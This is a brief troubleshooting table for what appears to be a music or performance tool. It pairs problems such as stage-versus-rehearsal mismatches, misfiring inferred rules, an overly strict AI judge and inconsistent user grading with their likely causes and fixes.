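| Good results in rehearsal, poor ones on stage | Different lighting, sensor position or style of playing | Record and test under stage conditions |
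| An inferred rule works on the edited case but misfires elsewhere | A condition that is too broad or too narrow | Inspect what it matched; add examples or edit the condition |
| An AI judge rejects outputs that the user accepts | A vague criterion, or a judge that reads it too strictly | Add graded examples; use code for anything countable |
| The user grades the same output differently on different days | A changed intention, or an unclear one | Update the written intention; grade earlier outputs again |
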